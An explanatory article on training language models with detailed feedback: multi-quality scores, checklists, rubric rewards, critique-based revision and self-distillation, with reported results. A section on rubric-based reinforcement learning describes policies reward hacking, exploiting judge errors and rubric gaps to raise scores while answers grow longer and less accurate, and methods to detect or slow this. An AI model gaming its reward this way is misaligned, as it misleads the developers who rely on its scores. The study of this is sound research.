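
A wrong mark can do more harm than no mark, because it concentrates the update on the wrong part of the answer. Guo and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate how much each word affected the quality of a response and used the ratings as token weights. The resulting model averaged 31.4, slightly below the 31.7 it had scored before training. Weights from a simple comparison of the original and edited texts worked much better, perhaps because an editor, unlike a rater, has to commit to a specific change.

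Even correct marks can also do harm if training uses them badly. FIGA penalises a removed token only if the model had given it a probability above about 0.55. When the team penalised every removed token, the average score fell from 34.9 to 28.1. Penalising only the improbable ones gave 29.3. The squeezing effect is a likely explanation, because it is worst for improbable tokens.

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, found mixed results in image generation. They compared simple feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a ranking, with detailed feedback on image quality and on how well the image matched its prompt. In controlled tests, where they knew which attributes determined the preference, detailed feedback could give better reward models. With real human judgements, it sometimes gave worse ones for the same budget. They attribute this to how the type of feedback interacts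 with the choice of model, and to mismatches between what people mean by a judgement and how the model treats it. A detailed label costs more, so it has to be at least as informative as the simple labels the same money would have bought.

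## Does it help to say why an answer is good or bad?

A rater who marks the false sentence in the Apollo answer could also record that the year is off by one. Feedback of this kind comes in three main forms, each more detailed than the last: scores for separate qualities, lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, and written critiques. In some experiments, each has produced better models than a single overall judgement. But something, usually another language model, has to interpret the reasons before they can change a model. Some policies trained on lists of criteria have learned to satisfy the list while their answers got worse.

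| Form of feedback | Usual source | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for separate qualities | People or a language model | Averaged to pick the better answer in each pair, for DPO or a reward model |
| Rubric or checklist | One language model writes the criteria and another grades answers | As the reward in GRPO, or to pick pairs for DPO |
| Written feedback | Test programs, people or a language model | As revised answers to imitate, or as a target for each token |

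### Scores for separate qualities

In UltraFeedback, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The dataset also includes an overall score. In HelpSteer, which preceded HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, people score each quality instead. Developers usually average the scores and treat the answer with the higher average as the chosen one.

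Ivison and colleagues compared the two kinds of UltraFeedback score by training the same 13-billion-parameter model on each with DPO. Choosing the better answers by averaged scores gave a benchmark average of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for choosing by the overall score. Reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following each improved by about two points, while factuality, coding and safety fell slightly.

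DPO received only binary labels in both cases, so the separate scores can only have helped by changing which answer was labelled better. One possible reason they helped is that averaging four scores reduces noise. But averaging can't remove errors that the scores share, as with ensembles of reward models. For example, a judge impressed by fluent writing may overrate all four qualities.

HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave an average of 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from HH-RLHF's 158,530 pairs. But the two datasets also had different prompts and answers, so HelpSteer's separate scores may not be why it did as well with far fewer pairs.

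Averaging discards most of what makes these scores informative. Suppose a judge scores the two Apollo answers like this:

| | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clearer, wrong year) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B (correct throughout) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |

Answer A wins on the average score, and the label doesn't record that B was more truthful. If truthfulness counted double, the averages would be 3.6 for A and 4.0 for B, so B would win. Developers can make this change later only if they have kept the separate scores. They can also train a separate reward model for each quality, as Wu and colleagues did for types of error, or score each sentence on several qualities, as in 2D-DPO. In any weighted sum, a gain in one quality can still make up for a loss in another.

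RLHF still needs a reward model to learn from these labels, and both RLHF and DPO inherit the judge's mistakes. If the judge can't identify the correct date of the first Moon landing, it will give answer A full marks for truthfulness.

### Checklists that pick DPO pairs

A general quality such as helpfulness doesn't specify what a particular request needs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated a checklist for each of 130,000 requests people had sent to chatbots. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions were whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete.

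To label the DPO pairs, the team sampled two answers to each request from the policy. The 72-billion-parameter model scored both answers on every question 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check a requirement, such as the number of commas, the program's result counted too. The answer with the higher weighted average was labelled "chosen". The team kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question.

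They compared these labels with labels from two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The judge gave UltraFeedback's four scores in one version and a single score in the other. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Source of DPO labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
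|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 72.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, single score | 68.9 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four scores | 69.1 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge, checklist | 72.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only source of labels that didn't lower any of these scores. They did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether an answer meets explicit requirements, although the gain on IFEval was only 0.1 points. Skywork did better on the two benchmarks of general requests, by more than 4 points on AlpacaEval. The results support the paper's title for requests with explicit requirements, but not for general requests.

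The table also shows that four separate scores worked better than a single score on four of the five benchmarks, with a 5-point lead on AlpacaEval. But the two versions used different scales and numbers of samples, so the number of qualities scored may not explain the whole difference.

The translation request shows how a checklist can help a judge. Without one, the judge gave both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages 100 out of 100. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. Skywork also ranked the two correctly, but it could be too sensitive to wording. It gave two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" scores of 33 and 8.

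However, Skywork was more accurate than the checklists on RewardBench, with 93.0% against 71.4% on safety and 98.1% against 88.5% on reasoning. As in the reward-model experiments, accuracy on fixed pairs did not determine which labels produced the better policy. The checklists' low safety score is also a reason not to rely on them for safety training.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, avoid excessive or irrelevant material, and use a suitable tone. Grading was also slow, taking about four days on eight H100 GPUs.

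### Rubrics as a reward

A checklist can also supply the reward during online training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science, using rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria per question. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the simplest version, these categories have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

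sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The table shows that question's rubric applied to two invented answers. The first gives no dose, and the second leaves out most of the explanation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
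| Recommends the safe initial dose | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows each step of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Discusses the patient's measurements | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Answer 1 gets the higher reward even though it doesn't answer the question. The essential criterion has the joint highest weight, but two or three less important criteria can together outweigh it.

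In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This usually worked better than the sum. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
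| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric raised the score by 8 points when there was no reference answer and by about 4 when there was one. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also does. Rubrics written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people, provided the model had a reference answer. Using the same general criteria for every prompt did worse in the main experiments.

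The comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs, so it doesn't show that rubrics improve on standard RLHF. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training reward and graded the main evaluations, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could still have scored well. A separate test with multiple-choice science questions avoids this problem. On that test, the rubric-trained model did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained with the judge alone.

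### Higher scores, worse answers

Developers who use a rubric as the reward don't have to train a reward model. But the judge that scores answers against the rubric is also a learned model, and a policy can exploit its errors through overoptimisation, as in RLHF. The rubric can also be wrong or incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested these two problems separately.

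To find the judge's errors, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had marked as newly met by the policy. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three rejected 39% of these judgements in medicine early in training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, counted claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one.

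A better judge did not solve the second problem. The team compared answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against answers from the same model before training. With the rubric, the three strong models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 less accurate and 2.91 less concise.

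In the rubrics analysed, criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. This imbalance may have contributed to the policy's answers becoming much longer and containing more claims, including more false ones, although the analysis shows only a correlation.

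Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the judge's growing errors without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the strong models' scores peaked. But a test based on the rubric is unlikely to reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

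### Is the sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the decline to adding up the criteria. The paper trains Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measures coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on question-specific criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on other criteria written by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

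| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points but appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers did not fix this, but changing how the judge's decisions were combined recovered some of the lost appropriateness.

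In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the first four criteria in the bicarbonate rubric form one group, worth 3.6, and the last three form another, worth 1.7. Answer 1 fails the first group because it gives no dose, so its reward falls from 0.81 to 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. Answer 2 stays at 0.68 and now ranks first. The paper's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids it.

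ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. The paper attributes part of the remaining loss to summing across groups, which still lets a policy make up for failing one group by satisfying another. But putting every criterion into a single group, which leaves nothing to sum, gave almost the same appropriateness (36.9), as did using the judge's overall score. Summing therefore explains at most part of the decline, and the rubric gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could explain much of the rest.

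The damage also depends on the task. In one test, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained policy's answers in dialogue and writing, so rubric rewards don't always make answers worse.

### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. Many criteria, such as good organisation, also recur across prompts, so one trick can earn credit on almost every prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. Within a step, all the answers to a prompt are still graded on the same criteria, so GRPO can compare them.

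They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

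Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropout raised the score from the stronger judge from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The peaks hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Stopping at the peak would have given a better science policy than training to the end with dropout, but developers need a more reliable judge to know when to stop.

Two methods from October 2026 change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks a rubric for defects and repairs them before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, which is similar to retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers.

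### Revising an answer and imitating the result

A written critique can describe a fault that no one thought to put in a rubric, but developers can't train a model on a comment such as "the year is wrong" in the way they can on a score. The simplest solution is to have a model read the critique and write a better answer. Developers can then use the new answer for supervised fine-tuning, or as the chosen response in a pair with the original, as Xu, Qiu and colleagues did with edited answers. *MulFeRL* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning by having the policy rewrite its answers in response to written feedback.

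Revision needs no trained reward model. But the critique affects training only through the revised answer, so if the reviser misreads the critique or adds a new mistake, the policy learns from the error too. Checking the revisions is therefore useful, and for code a program can do this.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on programming problems. The study gave Qwen3-8B feedback on its failed attempts, kept the new solutions that worked and fine-tuned the model on them. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 27.9% to 42.7%, slightly above the 41.2% from GRPO. However, the model had to write both an original and a revised answer, and it lost more of its earlier abilities than it did with GRPO.

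### The same model as student and teacher

Hübotter and colleagues' main method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), doesn't need a revised answer. The policy writes an answer and receives feedback. The same model then reads the question and the feedback, and computes how probable it now finds each token of the original answer. With the feedback in its prompt, the model serves as a teacher for the version without it. Each token gets the advantage

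log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one example from the paper, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is to leave out n. Suppose the model gave the "+ 1" in its code a probability of 0.80 without the feedback and gives it 0.10 with the feedback. The advantage is log(0.10/0.80) = −2.1, so training makes "+ 1" less likely. If the probability of the correct token, a closing bracket, rises from 0.15 to 0.85, that token's advantage is +1.7. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage near zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage.

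SDPO turns a comment on the whole answer into feedback on individual tokens, without anyone marking them. It also compares alternatives that the policy didn't write, such as the closing bracket, because the model computes probabilities for all possible next tokens anyway. The extra computation is small because the model only has to score an existing answer.

On the programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. To test whether the benefit came only from giving tokens different advantages, the team averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same one. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the feedback also helped by showing which answers were better overall.

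The feedback came from error messages and failed tests, and from the model's own correct solution to the same problem when it had found one. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with test output alone, 42.6% with solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Much of the gain therefore depended on having a correct solution to compare with, which an ordinary critique may not provide.

### When the teacher is too weak

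SDPO needs no separate reward model, but it relies on the policy to interpret the feedback correctly. Hübotter and colleagues found that its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and that it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one.

*VERPO* (September 2026) reports less favourable results for SDPO on five sets of science and tool-use problems that Hübotter and colleagues also used. The table shows average accuracy for GRPO, SDPO and the paper's own method.

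| Model | GRPO | SDPO | VERPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.5% | 35.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.1% | 62.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 71.4% |

On the smallest model, SDPO scored 12 points below GRPO. This understates the gap, because one of SDPO's five training runs collapsed to zero accuracy and the average uses that run's best score from before the collapse. For every method, the developers picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions, which makes all the scores somewhat too high and hides instability late in training.

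In both papers, SDPO works better with larger models. Their results for Qwen3-8B are also broadly similar. On the five tasks in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, that model averaged 72.0% with SDPO and 70.4% with GRPO. SDPO's largest gain on these tasks was with Olmo 3 7B, which averaged 68.0%, against 63.2% with GRPO. Whether SDPO clearly outperforms GRPO therefore depends on the task and the starting model as well as on model size.

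*VERPO* attributes the failures to the teacher's extra information. A model that has seen the correct answer may write more confidently or briefly, or in a different format, and a student that copies these habits without the information can get worse. The paper's method therefore keeps the ordinary GRPO reward and limits the teacher's influence at each token with the weight

w = h / (h + c)

where h measures how well the teacher's correction agrees with the direction of the GRPO update and c grows with how much the correction would change the policy. If h is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the weight is 0.75. If the correction goes against the GRPO update, h is zero and the method ignores the teacher. When the developers gave every token the full weight instead, training on chemistry problems collapsed on Qwen3-4B.

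This safeguard requires a program or answer key to check the answer, which open-ended requests lack. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes one test of self-distillation on such requests, in which the teacher had access to the rubric. The average score over seven benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 36.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 44.0 to 37.6 for Qwen3-8B, although these runs generated less text during training than the others in the comparison. Neither this test nor the SDPO and VERPO experiments used human-written critiques, so they do not show how much a policy could learn from a human rater's explanation.
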